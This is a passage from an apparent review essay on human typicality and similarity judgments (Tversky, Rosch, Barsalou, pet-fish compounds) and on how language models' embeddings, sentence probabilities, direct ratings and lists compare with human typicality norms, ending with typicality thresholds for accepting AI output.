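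Yearsley, Pothos and colleagues (2022), in *Context effects in similarity judgments*, suggest that the effect is hard to reproduce because it competes with an opposite one. In their first experiment, 210 people chose which of three spirals was most similar to a target. Two of the options were equally far from the target in size, one smaller and one larger, and the researchers varied the third. When the third spiral matched the target about as well as its neighbour, the option on the same side of the target, people preferred the option on the other side, as Tversky would predict. When the third spiral was clearly a worse match than its neighbour, they preferred the neighbour. The same switch appeared with lines when the third line was longer than the target but not when it was shorter, though the shorter lines also failed a check that equal steps in length looked equal.

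The second effect, attraction, can't come from substitution, because adding a similar option makes people choose the original more often. It is also a problem for Tversky's account, because the options fall into the same groups in both cases and only the quality of the third option changes. As Yearsley and colleagues note, Choplin and Hummel (2005) had already found attraction in similarity ratings as well as in choices.

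Ratings provide some support for Tversky's broader idea that context changes the weight of features. He asked people to rate the similarity of neighbouring countries, such as Italy and Switzerland or Brazil and Uruguay. Average similarity was higher when the list mixed European and American pairs than when every pair came from one continent. Being European distinguishes some countries from others only on a mixed list, so sharing that feature makes two countries seem more similar there. People rated pairs rather than choosing between options, so substitution can't explain the result. However, the result was only just statistically significant.

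Reversals can even occur within one set of stimuli. *Similarity in context* (Goldstone, Medin and Halberstadt, 1997) reports reliable cycles, in which people judged a target more similar to A than to B, more similar to B than to C, and more similar to C than to A. Three distances from one point can't form a cycle, but a simple comparison rule can produce one. Suppose the options differ from the target by these amounts on three dimensions.

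| Option | First dimension | Second dimension | Third dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

With equal weights, all three options are equally far from the target. But if people favour whichever option is closer on more dimensions, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each time by two dimensions to one. These judgments don't put the options in a single order, so a metric can't reproduce them.

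### Coffee, tea and milk

Roth and Shoben (1983) tested whether a sentence can change typicality. People read, for example, that two secretaries gossiped over a beverage during their midmorning break, and then rated how well different drinks fitted their idea of the beverage in the sentence. They rated coffee highest, then tea, then milk. When the sentence described a truck driver having a beverage and a donut at a truck stop, they still rated coffee highest, but put milk above tea.

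The ratings don't fit a fixed space in which the context picks a best example and people rate the other drinks by their distance from it. Coffee was the best example in both sentences, and tea is more similar to coffee than milk is, so tea would rate above milk in both. The space itself, or the way people use it, would have to change for the truck stop sentence.

Another of Roth and Shoben's experiments, described in *Context and Structure in Conceptual Combination* (Medin and Shoben, 1988), measured reading times instead of ratings. People read that Mary saw a bird, and then that she was very fond of ducks. They read the second sentence faster if the bird had been swimming, and slower if it had been on a telephone wire, than after a neutral sentence in which Mary just watched it all day. Birds that people rate as typical without any context had a reading-time advantage only after the neutral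 sentence.

Typicality ratings also depend on the point of view people take. Barsalou and Sewell (1984) asked American students to rate typicality as various other people would. The students rated robins and sparrows as highly typical birds from an American point of view, and swans and peacocks as highly typical from a Chinese one. The ratings from the Chinese point of view show what the students believed about Chinese people, not what Chinese people think. Students who took the same point of view agreed with one another, so the differences between points of view weren't just noise.

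Scott (2003), in *Some New Evidence for Concept Stability*, objects that such experiments may not change a concept. A person who reads about the secretaries may instead form a new concept, "beverage that secretaries drink in the morning", and rate the drinks against that, which would leave the ordinary concept of a beverage unchanged. This matters for theories of how people store concepts, but less for anyone who wants to use typicality as a standard, because either way a person who asks for "a beverage" at a truck stop has a different typicality ranking in mind from the one in the norms.

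Imagining someone else's goals doesn't always change which members of a category people consider typical. Kim and Murphy (2011) described cigarettes as addictive or nonaddictive and asked people to rate them from the perspective of, for example, a smoker or a maker of quit-smoking kits. The perspective changed which cigarettes people rated as ideal but not which ones they rated as typical.

### Reliable averages and modest agreement

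If people supply different contexts for themselves when a rating task gives none, that would help to explain why Barsalou found correlations of only .3 to .6 between two people's ratings. Yet Rosch's average ratings hardly changed from one half of her raters to the other. Both findings can be true because averaging cancels individual differences. If any two people's ratings correlate at $r$, the averages of two separate groups of $n$ people should correlate at

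$$R_n = \frac{n\,r}{1+(n-1)\,r}.$$

| Correlation between two people | Groups of 10 | Groups of 25 | Groups of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .30 | .81 | .91 | .98 |
| .45 | .89 | .95 | .99 |
| .60 | .94 | .97 | .99 |

Rosch split her raters into halves of about 104 people each, and the lowest correlation she reported between the halves' average ratings was .97. Averages of that many ratings can correlate this highly when two individuals correlate at only about .24. Her result is therefore compatible with even the lowest agreement that Barsalou found.

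Even a reliable average may not match any individual's judgment. For example, some raters thought tomatoes were good examples of vegetables, while others thought they were poor ones. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues looked for such groups by clustering people's similarity ratings and feature judgments. They then used a method ecologists developed for counting unseen species to estimate that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty distinguishable variants of meaning.

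One person's typicality ratings also change somewhat from one occasion to the next. Scott thinks this instability is less serious than it sounds. Most of the changes affected items of intermediate typicality, where a rating scale leaves the most room for change, and people were more consistent when they ranked items instead of rating them. Scott also tested whether the usual printed lists make ratings artificially stable because raters can infer from them what kind of category the researcher has in mind. Thirty-one students saw items one at a time on a screen, with ten categories mixed together, and Scott concluded that the results still supported the view that concepts are stable.

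Specifying the context reduces the disagreement. Yeh and Barsalou (2006) report that when the task named a situation, the correlation between two people's ratings rose from .45 to .70, and the correlation between one person's ratings two weeks apart rose from .81 to .88. By the formula above, ten raters who know the context give about as reliable an average as 25 who don't. The average also predicts individual ratings better, since a person's ratings should correlate with the average of a very large group at $\sqrt r$, which rises from .67 to .84. Much of the apparent disagreement about what is ordinary may therefore come from people interpreting the question differently.

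### Ideals

Family resemblance does little to explain what makes something a good example of "things to save from a burning house". Children, pets, photo albums and jewellery are all good examples, but they have hardly anything in common except that people would want to save them.

Barsalou (1985) proposed that the best examples of a category built around a goal are those closest to an ideal, the property that best serves the category's purpose. For foods to eat on a diet, the ideal is zero calories. Ordinary diet foods contain calories, so the ideal lies at the edge of the category rather than at its average.

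Barsalou compared ideals with two other predictors of typicality. One was central tendency, which is how similar an item is on average to the other members of its category. The other was how often people thought the item came up as a member of the category, which differs from its overall familiarity. For example, a chair is familiar but seldom comes up as something to save from a fire. Because the three predictors are correlated, Barsalou calculated how well each predicted typicality with the others held constant.

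In common categories such as fruit, central tendency, ideals and frequency each contributed separately to typicality, and central tendency contributed the most. In categories built around a goal, central tendency contributed almost nothing independently, while ideals and frequency both mattered a good deal. So a score based on similarity to known members can work well for fruit but fail for a goal-based category such as diet foods, even if similarity is measured perfectly.

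To test whether ideals can cause typicality, Barsalou described fictional people who differed in how often they did five activities, such as jogging, reading the newspaper and writing poetry. Some participants learned that these people were either physical education teachers or current events teachers, and they judged the physical education teachers who jogged most to be the most typical. Others learned the same groups as "Q programmers" and "Z programmers", and their typicality ratings followed overall resemblance. Changing only the labels therefore changed the typicality order. Scott objects that the first group already had a concept of a physical education teacher, and may have ignored the other four activities because they seemed irrelevant to it.

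Experts can judge typicality by ideals even in natural categories. Lynch, Coley and Medin (2000) collected typicality ratings of trees from taxonomists, landscapers, park maintenance workers and students. Resemblance to other trees was not the main influence on any group's ratings. The students mostly gave high ratings to trees they had heard of. The experts gave low ratings to "weedy" trees, meaning ones with undesirable habits of growth. The taxonomists and landscapers also favoured tall trees, which suggests that their ideal height was above average.

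Experts don't all have the same ideals, either. Burnett, Medin, Ross and Blok (2005) compared Native American Menominee fishing experts in Wisconsin with European American ones. The Menominee experts rated sturgeon and trout, which they particularly valued, as most typical, while the European Americans rated game fish highest. The groups lived in similar surroundings, and resemblance to other fish did not determine their ratings, so the difference probably reflects what each group values in a fish.

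Typicality norms usually come from student ratings, so these results matter for the choice of raters. A landscaper and a student who both ask for an ordinary tree may want different trees, and collecting more student ratings would only give a more precise estimate of the average student's answer.

### Extremes and caricatures

Models of typicality can represent an ideal as a point or as a direction. The caricatures that Voorspoels and colleagues found are points. Ameel and Storms (2006) had already found, in *From prototypes to caricatures*, that such points could predict typicality better than the average when the space included neighbouring categories.

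The position of a category's caricature depends on the neighbouring categories. The features that distinguish birds from fish are not the ones that distinguish birds from bats, so the caricature of a bird shifts when the comparison changes. This is another way the typicality ranking of birds can change even if each bird's position stays the same.

Voorspoels, Vanpaemel and Storms (2011) went a step further and replaced the point with a direction. In their ideal dimension model, the typicality of item $i$ depends on a weighted sum of its coordinates,

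$$T(i) = \sum_{k=1}^{M} w_k\,x_{ik},$$

where $x_{ik}$ is its position on dimension $k$ and a weight can be positive or negative. For a landscaper's trees, height might have a positive weight and weediness a negative one. In eleven everyday categories, this model predicted typicality better than a prototype at the average and better than an exemplar model. It also did better on a measure that penalizes models for being flexible enough to fit anything, which strengthens the case that people really do rate some categories by a direction.

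A weighted sum has no best value, so a taller tree always scores higher, even if it is taller than any tree that has ever grown. We can't tell from the ratings whether people would find such a tree more typical, because they rated only real members of each category.

### Pet fish

Many requests combine concepts, such as a wooden spoon or a vegetarian burrito, and no table of norms can list every combination. Osherson and Smith (1981) argued that prototype theory can't explain how people judge typicality for these compounds. They considered a rule from fuzzy set theory, under which a thing's degree of membership in "pet fish" is the smaller of its degrees for "pet" and "fish". If typicality works the same way and a guppy scores 0.5 as a pet and 0.4 as a fish, it must score 0.4 as a pet fish, but most people think it is an excellent one.

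Averaging the two scores doesn't solve the problem. In data that Medin and Shoben describe, things were often more typical of the compound than of either part, and an average can never exceed the larger of the two scores.

In studies from the late 1980s, James Hampton found related problems with category membership. People tended to say that chess is not a sport but accept it as a sport that is also a game, even though anything that is both must be a sport. Hampton also found that compound concepts can gain properties that people don't normally list for either part. Pet birds, for example, live in cages and may talk.

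Defenders of prototypes reply that the rule for combining scores is at fault. Prototype theory doesn't require people to judge a pet fish by scoring it once as a pet and once as a fish, then comparing the numbers. In Hampton's account, people first combine the properties of pets and fish into a new prototype. They keep the properties that are important to both concepts, drop those that are impossible together, such as fur and living underwater, and add others from what they know. A guppy can then resemble the new prototype more closely than it resembles either of the old ones.

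Another reply, which Kamp and Partee (1995) and Osherson and Smith (1997) both defended, is to separate typicality from membership. A guppy is fully a pet, fully a fish and fully a pet fish, so the rule from fuzzy set theory works for its membership and fails only for its typicality. This resolves the guppy case but not the chess case, where the judgments that break the rule are about membership.

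Smith and Osherson later developed a prototype model for adjective-noun combinations. Each property of the noun has votes that reflect how common it is, and each dimension, such as colour, has a weight. The adjective moves all the votes on its dimension to the value it names and raises that dimension's weight. In Medin and Shoben's illustration, an apple has 25 votes for red and 5 for green. For "red apple", all 30 go to red and the weight of colour rises from 1 to 2. The model then scores a picture by adding the matching votes and subtracting those that only the picture or only the prototype has.

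Suppose a picture shows a brown apple, with 30 votes for brown. Its colour contributes these amounts to the three scores.

| Concept | Matching votes | Mismatching votes | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0 | 60 | 1 | −60 |
| Red apple | 0 | 60 | 2 | −120 |
| Brown apple | 30 | 0 | 2 | +60 |

The model rates a picture of a brown apple as a poor example of an apple, a terrible example of a red apple and a very good example of a brown apple, which matches people's judgments. It builds a new prototype for the compound concept instead of combining the typicality scores of its parts, so it can explain why a guppy is a typical pet fish but not a typical pet or a typical fish.

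An adjective can change more than the dimension it names. Medin and Shoben found that people consider small spoons more typical than large ones, but large wooden spoons more typical than small wooden ones. Wooden spoons are usually for cooking, so the word "wooden" also changes the expected size. A maker that merely replaced an ordinary spoon's metal with wood would produce a small wooden spoon, which is not an ordinary wooden spoon. A property's importance also can't be inferred from how common it is. Being curved matters more for a boomerang than for a banana, even if both are equally likely to be curved.

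### One space with changing weights

Defenders of geometric models can accept that context reverses typicality and still keep one space. Things stay where they are, and only the attention weights change with the context. Suppose the prototype is at (0, 0), item A is at (3, 1) and item B is at (1, 3). Using city-block distance:

| Weights | Distance of A | Distance of B | More typical item |
|---|---|---|---|
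| (0.8, 0.2) | 2.6 | 1.4 | B |
| (0.2, 0.8) | 1.4 | 2.6 | A |

No single set of weights gives both orders. With weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the distance of A minus the distance of B is

$$(3w_1 + w_2) - (w_1 + 3w_2) = 2(w_1 - w_2),$$

so A is more typical only when $w_1$ is smaller than $w_2$, and B only when it is larger. A reversal like this refutes a fixed metric. It doesn't refute fixed positions with a different metric for each context.

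The weights can't produce every reversal. If B were at (1, 1) and A at (3, 3), B would be closer on both dimensions and no positive weights could make A more typical. In a space with many dimensions, this seldom rules out a reversal between two items, because each is usually closer on at least one. The restriction on a whole ranking is much stronger. With two dimensions, each pair of items can change places at most once as $w_1$ goes from 0 to 1. Twenty drinks form 190 pairs, so changing the weights can produce at most 191 rankings, out of about $2.4\times10^{18}$ possible ones. With five dimensions the maximum is about 54 million, still a tiny fraction. If rankings from many contexts all fell within that fraction, it would be good evidence for the geometric reply.

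The simplest version fails for wooden spoons. If changing the material makes the prototype a small wooden spoon, then a small wooden spoon matches it exactly, and no positive weights can make a large one closer. But an exemplar model can produce the reversal without changing any weights. Suppose a person remembers three small metal spoons and two large wooden ones, and each difference in size or material multiplies similarity by 0.2.

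| Candidate | Summed similarity |
|---|---|
| Small metal spoon | 3.08 |
| Large wooden spoon | 2.12 |
| Small wooden spoon | 1.00 |
| Large metal spoon | 1.00 |

People rate small spoons as more typical than large ones, but among wooden spoons they rate large ones as more typical. So some effects that look like a change of context may only show that a single average is a poor summary of a varied category.

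Roth and Shoben's results for drinks are harder to explain with a fixed metric, because the same drinks changed typicality order when the sentence changed. Changing weights could explain this if, in the context of a truck stop, milk is more similar to coffee than tea is. Asking people to rate those similarities with the truck stop in mind would test this directly.

As with the triangle inequality, though, this reply explains little unless researchers can predict the weights in advance. Tversky's diagnosticity hypothesis does offer a prediction. When one set of participants sorts the countries into groups, the features that separate those groups should get more weight in other participants' judgments. This prediction mostly failed in Evers and Lakens's rankings, even though the sorting changed as expected. The spirals that Yearsley and colleagues used are harder to explain with weights, because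 they differed only in size. Changing the weight of a single dimension multiplies every distance by the same number, so it can't make one of two equally distant spirals closer to the target.

A fairer test for everyday categories would name the context and use different items for fitting and testing. Researchers could estimate the weights from ratings of half the drinks at the truck stop and then predict the ratings of the other half. Yeh and Barsalou found higher agreement when situations were named, which suggests there is something consistent to predict. Accurate predictions would show that one set of weights works for a whole context, but researchers would still have to collect ratings for each new context or find a rule for deriving the weights from a description of the situation.

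Changing the weights of dimensions doesn't seem to explain every effect of context. Medin and Shoben found that people judge grey to be more similar to white than to black for hair, but more similar to black than to white for clouds. If the three colours are points on a line from black to white, changing the line's weight multiplies every distance by the same factor, so it can't change whether grey is closer to white or black. A geometric theorist could answer that grey hair and grey clouds are different shades, so "grey" stands for a different point in each case. That would preserve the space, but we would have to know the noun before placing the adjective in it.

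Sileno, Bloch and colleagues build this dependence into their account in *Similarity and Contrast on Conceptual Spaces for Pertinent Description Generation*. They describe a thing by subtracting the prototype of its category from it. A "red" dog, for example, is brownish, but it differs from the typical dog in the direction of red. They define similarity through such contrasts instead of through distance in the space, to try to explain asymmetry and the diagnosticity effect. They keep the space fixed but no longer treat its distances as the similarities people report.

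### Similar in what respect

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a more general objection in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972). Any two things share countless properties, so calling them similar means little unless we specify in what respect. In his example, people at an airport can disagree about which bags are most alike without any of them being wrong. An onlooker may group the bags by shape and colour, while a pilot cares about weight and a passenger cares about each bag's destination and owner.

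If Goodman is right, no single similarity space is the true one, because people who compare the same bags for different purposes are answering different questions. A fixed metric might still reproduce their answers to one of those questions.

Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, agreed that a claim of similarity must specify the respects in which things are alike, but denied that this makes similarity arbitrary. They argued that comparing two things helps determine those respects in systematic ways. In one of their demonstrations, people compared an ambiguous figure with a figure that had either three or four prongs, and tended to describe the ambiguous figure as having the same number.

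This flexibility is systematic enough to study, but it counts against the reply that only the weights change. The ambiguous figure had no settled number of prongs before the comparison, so it had no fixed position for the weights to act on. Burritos are less ambiguous, and people can say which respect they care about. A photographer asked which of two burritos is more like an ordinary one may compare their shapes, while a toxicologist may compare their ingredients. The photographer's ratings will be just as reliable as the toxicologist's, so a person who wants to know about similarity in ingredients has to ask for it.

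## Typicality and asymmetric similarity in AI models

Nobody can rate every burrito an AI might make, so an AI that limits itself to ordinary ones has to estimate how typical each one is. Language models separate categories well, but within a category they usually match human typicality judgments only moderately. The result also depends on which of four common methods researchers use to get a typicality score from the model.

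| Method | Score for a robin | What else affects the score |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance | How close the embedding of "robin" is to that of "bird", or to the average of many birds | The layer of the network |
| Sentence probability | How probable the model makes "a robin is a bird" | How common the word "robin" is |
| Direct question | The number the model gives for how typical a robin is | The wording and language of the question |
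| Listing | How often and how early the model names robins in a list of birds | How random its answers are |

An embedding is the list of numbers a model uses to represent a word, a passage or a picture. The first two methods require access to a model's internal numbers, so researchers mostly use them on open models. Many of the models below are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so their low scores don't show a limit on what AI can do.

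Studies also differ in how they measure human typicality. Some use typicality ratings, while others use how readily people name an item when they list a category's members. Uyeda and Mandler found a correlation of only .55 between the two measures, so a model that reproduced human ratings perfectly could still correlate well below 1 with the listing data.

### Distances between embeddings

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of embeddings against the classic norms. It covers more than 40 language models and uses 1,049 items in 34 categories, taken from the work of Rosch and of McCloskey and Glucksberg.

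Shani and colleagues first tested category boundaries. They clustered the items using only the models' embeddings and compared the clusters with the human categories, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. Models averaged about .55 at their best layer. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, reached .60, which equalled or beat models a hundred times its size.

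To test typicality within categories, they ranked each category's items by the cosine similarity between the item's embedding and that of the category name, such as "robin" and "bird", and compared the ranking with human ratings. Cosine similarity depends on the angle between two embeddings. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The correlation with human ratings was .38 for BERT but below .15 for most text-generating models, such as Llama and Qwen. The layers that separated categories best did worse on typicality than the input layer.

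Shani and colleagues conclude that the models miss the prototype structure of human categories. Their measurement doesn't establish this, because a network can hold information that doesn't show up in the angle between two word embeddings, and an input embedding represents a word before the network has processed it in any context. The symmetry of cosine similarity can't explain the low scores, since each item gets only one score per category.

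*How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?* reports somewhat better results for 27 categories. Each category's prototype was the average of its items, and human lists were the standard for comparison. The best language model, MiniLM, reached an average correlation of .43, and the much older GloVe reached .42. The best model trained only on pictures reached .15.

The same paper shows how much the method matters within a single model. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, so it can compare words with words, pictures with pictures, or pictures with words.

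| What CLIP compared | Average correlation with human lists |
|---|---|
| Name of the item with name of the category | .41 |
| Pictures of the item with the average of the category's pictures | .27 |
| Pictures of the item with name of the category | .10 |

The last method is the most obvious way to check whether a new object looks like a burrito, but it barely tracked typicality. Single pictures are also unreliable. When another vision model, VGG-19, used an average of many pictures of each bird, its correlation with the human data was .24. With one random picture per bird, the correlation averaged .09 and ranged from −.25 to .47. Some of this noise is understandable, because a photograph can show an odd-looking robin while the human data are about robins in general. But an AI checking something it has just made has only that one object.

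In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead gave LLaMA3-70B a few descriptions paired with the words they define, followed by a new description. They took the embedding from the point where the model was about to produce the missing word. Using descriptions avoids the ambiguity of words such as "bat".

They then assigned each of 962 concepts to the category with the nearest average, leaving the concept itself out of the average. With 24 example pairs, this put 90.6% of the concepts in the right category, compared with 77.9% for FastText, an older set of word embeddings. Comparing concepts with individual members instead of averages worked about as well. But this tests category boundaries rather than typicality, because a penguin counts as correct if it is closer to the average bird than to any other category's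 average, even if the model places it closer to the average bird than a robin is.

Xu and colleagues also predicted human ratings of particular features, such as the size of animals. They gave the model the two extremes, a whale and an ant, and used the difference between the two embeddings as a scale on which to place other animals. Across 52 combinations of category and feature, the median correlation with human ratings was .82. The method resembles the ideal dimension model, in which typicality depends on position along a direction, although these ratings were not of typicality. If a landscaper's ideal tree is tall, a scale for height might predict the landscaper's typicality ratings, but Xu and colleagues did not test this.

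### The probability of a sentence

A model that predicts text assigns a probability to every sentence, which we can split into two parts:

$$P(\text{a robin is a bird}) = P(\text{a robin}) \times P(\text{is a bird} \mid \text{a robin}).$$

Only the second part concerns the category. The first part is higher for common words, so a turkey might outscore a more typical bird just because people write about turkeys more often.

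*Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models* (2023) avoids this problem by changing the item and measuring only the probability of the category name. That probability rose with typicality in nearly all categories, though how strongly varied a lot. The study also measured the models' uncertainty, which rose as items became less typical in models trained to fill in missing words but fell in models trained to predict the next word. An AI that flagged burritos as unusual whenever it was uncertain could therefore flag the wrong ones.

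Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, used whole sentences to study narrower categories in Italian. They had 365 people list kinds of 187 everyday things, such as kinds of dog or kinds of drinking glass. A kind's availability score was higher if more people named it and named it early. The researchers put the most and least available kinds of each thing into sentences of the form "X is a type of Y". A model was correct if it assigned a higher probability to the sentence with the more available kind. Guessing would be correct half the time.

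| Gap in availability | LLaMA-3.1-70B, the best model | Average of eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 59% | 47% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 61% | 52% |
| Above 0.4 | 70% | 61% |

Each row covers only 55 to 75 pairs, so a score of 59% could easily be luck, while 70% is unlikely to be. The two models that also process images, LLaVA and Idefics2, did no better than the text models. At least a tenth of the participants had named even the least available kinds, so the test doesn't show whether a model would recognise a bizarre glass.

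Earlier work on broader categories found similarly modest agreement. *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (2021) tested models on sentences that place an item in a category, such as "football is a sport". Pedrotti and colleagues report that the models' correlations with human ratings ranged from .24 to .41.

### Asking for a rating

The highest correlations come from asking a model how typical something is. Gupta, Haarer and colleagues did this with GPT-4o-mini in five languages in *Cross-Language Typicality Effects in a Multilingual Large Language Model* (2025). They told the model to answer as a 35-year-old from the relevant country, explained typicality, and asked it to rate items in eight categories on a scale from 1 to 10. They averaged ten ratings per item and compared the resulting rankings with lists that people had written or spoken.

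| Language | Correlation | Source of the human lists |
|---|---|---|
| French | .74 | 200 university students |
| English | .69 | 246 adults |
| German | .46 | 20 participants |
| Spanish | .44 | 284 university students |
| Portuguese | .17 | More than 300 children |

The Portuguese result is hard to interpret because the model answered as an adult and the lists came from children. The German lists came from very few people. The correlation for English is higher than the .55 Uyeda and Mandler found for human ratings. The comparison is rough because the categories differ, but a model that rated items exactly as people do might have a lower correlation than GPT-4o-mini did. GPT-4o-mini's ratings may partly reflect how familiar an item is, which also affects how readily people name it.

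The instruction to answer as a local didn't always produce local answers. When GPT-4o-mini answered in Spanish as a Spaniard, its ratings correlated above .58 with the American lists but only .44 with the Spanish ones. The American comparison used only items that appeared in all five languages, which may have made agreement easier. Still, an AI could score well on typicality in general and apply American standards to a request from Madrid.

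Pedrotti and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Heyman and Heyman, in which ChatGPT's typicality ratings correlated with human ones at .60 to .64, comparable to human participants. This fits Barsalou's figures for agreement between two people, which imply that one person's ratings should correlate at about .55 to .77 with the average of a large group.

Direct questions work less well for events. *Hey, guess what* (2026) compares people's and models' judgments of which events are typical in a given situation, scoring agreement on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Of 28 combinations of model and prompt, only GPT-5.4 with written reasoning scored above .4 for both typical events (.43) and atypical events (.51). This matters because a conservative planner has to judge both whether a burrito is ordinary and whether a sequence of actions is an ordinary way to get one.

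### Lists and invented members

Asking a model to list members of a category is closer to asking it to produce a member. *Golden Gate Bridge, as Always?* (2026) uses this method to identify the places models treat as prototypical. Pedrotti and colleagues used it for their Italian categories, and the overlap between the five kinds most available to people and the five most available to a model never averaged more than 24%.

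The models also made up some of the kinds they listed. About 18% of those from LLaMA-3.1-70B never occurred in a large collection of Italian text. The model extended a real phrase, "candelabrum with 5 arms", to other numbers, such as 13. It also invented a white Scotch fir and a geranium with oak leaves. These answers follow the pattern of real examples but have no known counterpart in the world, like a screwdriver that satisfies a learned rule but resembles no screwdriver anyone has used.

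How often a model names something depends partly on its temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) studies the words that people and models associate with a given word. Samples of 100 people gave an average of 38.4 different first answers per word, compared with 14.5 for Mistral, 6.8 for Llama and 1.4 for Qwen at a temperature of 1. Raising the temperature generally made the answers more varied but less typical of people. If the same pattern holds when models name members of a category, Qwen's answers would show which bird it ranks first but almost nothing about how it ranks the others.

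### Why cosine similarity has no direction

For two embeddings $a$ and $b$, cosine similarity is

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}.$$

Swapping $a$ and $b$ doesn't change their similarity, because $a_i b_i$ equals $b_i a_i$. For embeddings of length 1, as for the vectors in Jäkel and colleagues' reply to Tversky and Gati, ranking pairs by similarity gives the same order as ranking them by ordinary distance. A system that compares countries this way must give the same similarity for North Korea to China as for China to North Korea.

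Other calculations inside a language model are not symmetric. In attention, the step that lets a model relate one word to another, one matrix turns the first word into a "query" and a different matrix turns the second into a "key". The score is

$$(W_Q a)\cdot(W_K b) = a^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, b.$$

Suppose $a = (1,0)$, $b = (0,1)$ and

$$W_Q^{\top} W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

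The score is 0.8 from $a$ to $b$ and 0.2 from $b$ to $a$, although their cosine similarity is 0 both ways.

Researchers can also choose an asymmetric measure. *Similarity Field Theory* (2025) notes that machine learning already uses several, including KL divergence, which measures how poorly one probability distribution approximates another. If two outcomes have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 under one distribution and 0.9 and 0.1 under the other, the divergence is 0.51 in one direction and 0.37 in the other. *Semantic Conditional Similarity (SCS)* (2026) keeps a symmetric function but first conditions one document on another. Swapping the documents' roles changes what the function compares, so the result can differ.

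A model that answers in words is even less constrained. It processes the two names in order, so its similarity rating can differ when the order changes. Experiments are needed to determine whether it shows the human asymmetry.

### Country pairs in both orders

In *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models*, Uprety, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave Tversky and Gati's 21 pairs of countries to eight models, including GPT-4 and several versions of Llama. They tested each model with three wordings at four temperatures, for a total of 96 settings. They counted a setting as human-like if ratings were reliably higher when the less prominent country came first, but did not reliably differ when both orders appeared in one prompt.

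The paper reports nine such settings, though its table lists eight. Either count is weak evidence of a human-like effect, because about five of the 96 settings would meet the first condition by chance if order made no difference. GPT-4 met both conditions with the wording closest to the original study, but at only one of the four temperatures.

Three of the eight listed settings used the question "how similar are A and B?", for which the contrast model predicts no asymmetry. The effects in those three settings may have more to do with word order in the prompt than with the prominence of the countries.

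The lack of a consistent effect doesn't make the models unlike people, since Aguilar and Medin often found none in people either. A difference from people is clearer in the prompts with both orders, where GPT-4 and two Llama 3 models always gave identical scores. Uprety and colleagues expected people to do the same, but Aguilar and Medin's participants gave asymmetric ratings in that situation.

### A network that uses the contrast model

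*Tversky Neural Networks* (Doumbouya, Jurafsky and Manning, 2025) builds the contrast model into a neural network. In the contrast model, an object either has a feature or lacks it, but networks learn through small adjustments to numbers. The paper therefore represents each feature as a vector $f_k$, which the network learns. An object $a$ has the feature if $a \cdot f_k$ is positive, and the size of $a \cdot f_k$ measures how much of the feature it has. The network can then add up the features that two objects share and those that only one of them has.

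Take the toy train and the real train again, with two features, $f_1 = (1,0)$ and $f_2 = (0,1)$. Let the toy be $(2,-1)$ and the real train $(2,3)$. They share 2 units of the first feature, and only the real train has the second, with 3 units. With $\theta = 1$, $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.2$,

$$S(\text{toy},\text{real}) = 2 - 0.8\times 0 - 0.2\times 3 = 1.4,$$

$$S(\text{real},\text{toy}) = 2 - 0.8\times 3 - 0.2\times 0 = -0.4.$$

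The cosine similarity of the same two vectors is 0.12 in both directions.

The final layer of a standard classifier compares its input with one learned vector per category by taking their dot product, which is the numerator of the cosine formula. Doumbouya and colleagues treat these vectors as prototypes and replace the dot product with the contrast model, whose weights the network also learns. They tested the new layer in the image network ResNet-50 on bird photographs and in GPT-2 on text. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better.

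| Task and training | Measure | Standard layer | Tversky layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, training only the last layer | Accuracy | 36.0% | 44.9% |
| Birds, training the whole network from scratch | Accuracy | 61.3% | 65.7% |
| Birds, retraining a whole pretrained network | Accuracy | 83.6% | 83.7% |
| Text, training GPT-2 from scratch | Perplexity | 136.0 | 125.9 |
| Text, retraining a pretrained GPT-2 | Perplexity | 20.0 | 20.5 |

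The text results are for versions of GPT-2 that reuse their word embeddings as prototypes. The paper's headline gain of 24.7%, measured relative to the standard layer's accuracy, comes from the first row. The gain nearly disappears when the whole pretrained network is trained. GPT-2 trained from scratch improved with 35% fewer parameters, but the pretrained version got slightly worse with 20% more parameters.

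Asymmetry may not be the reason for the gains. The new layer is also nonlinear, so on its own it can learn rules that a standard layer can't, such as "one or the other but not both". It also had more parameters in the bird experiments. And a classifier always compares the input with the prototype, never the reverse, so these tasks don't require it to get both directions right.

The trained networks learned $\alpha > \beta$, as Tversky's focusing hypothesis predicts for people, so the input's distinctive features counted more than the prototype's. This weighting is safer when the input is a poisoned burrito, provided that the network has learned a feature for poison.

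The layer can also represent asymmetries that item biases can't. Suppose $a$ has 3 units of one feature, $c$ has 1 unit of another, and $b$ has 1 unit of each. With the weights above, $S(a,b) - S(b,a) = 0.6$, $S(b,c) - S(c,b) = -0.6$ and $S(c,a) - S(a,c) = 1.2$. If item biases explained the asymmetry, these differences would sum to zero, but they sum to 1.2 because the layer doesn't count differences in how much of a shared feature two things have, as in the bird experiments. Doumbouya and colleagues did not train or test the layer on human similarity ratings, so nobody yet knows whether this flexibility helps to predict human judgments.

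## Typicality as a test for accepting or rejecting an AI's output

A typicality score limits what an AI makes only when someone turns it into a rule. The simplest rule accepts a candidate $x$ if

$$T(x) \ge \tau,$$

where $T(x)$ is the candidate's typicality and $\tau$ is a threshold. If a candidate falls short, the AI discards it or passes it to a person for checking.

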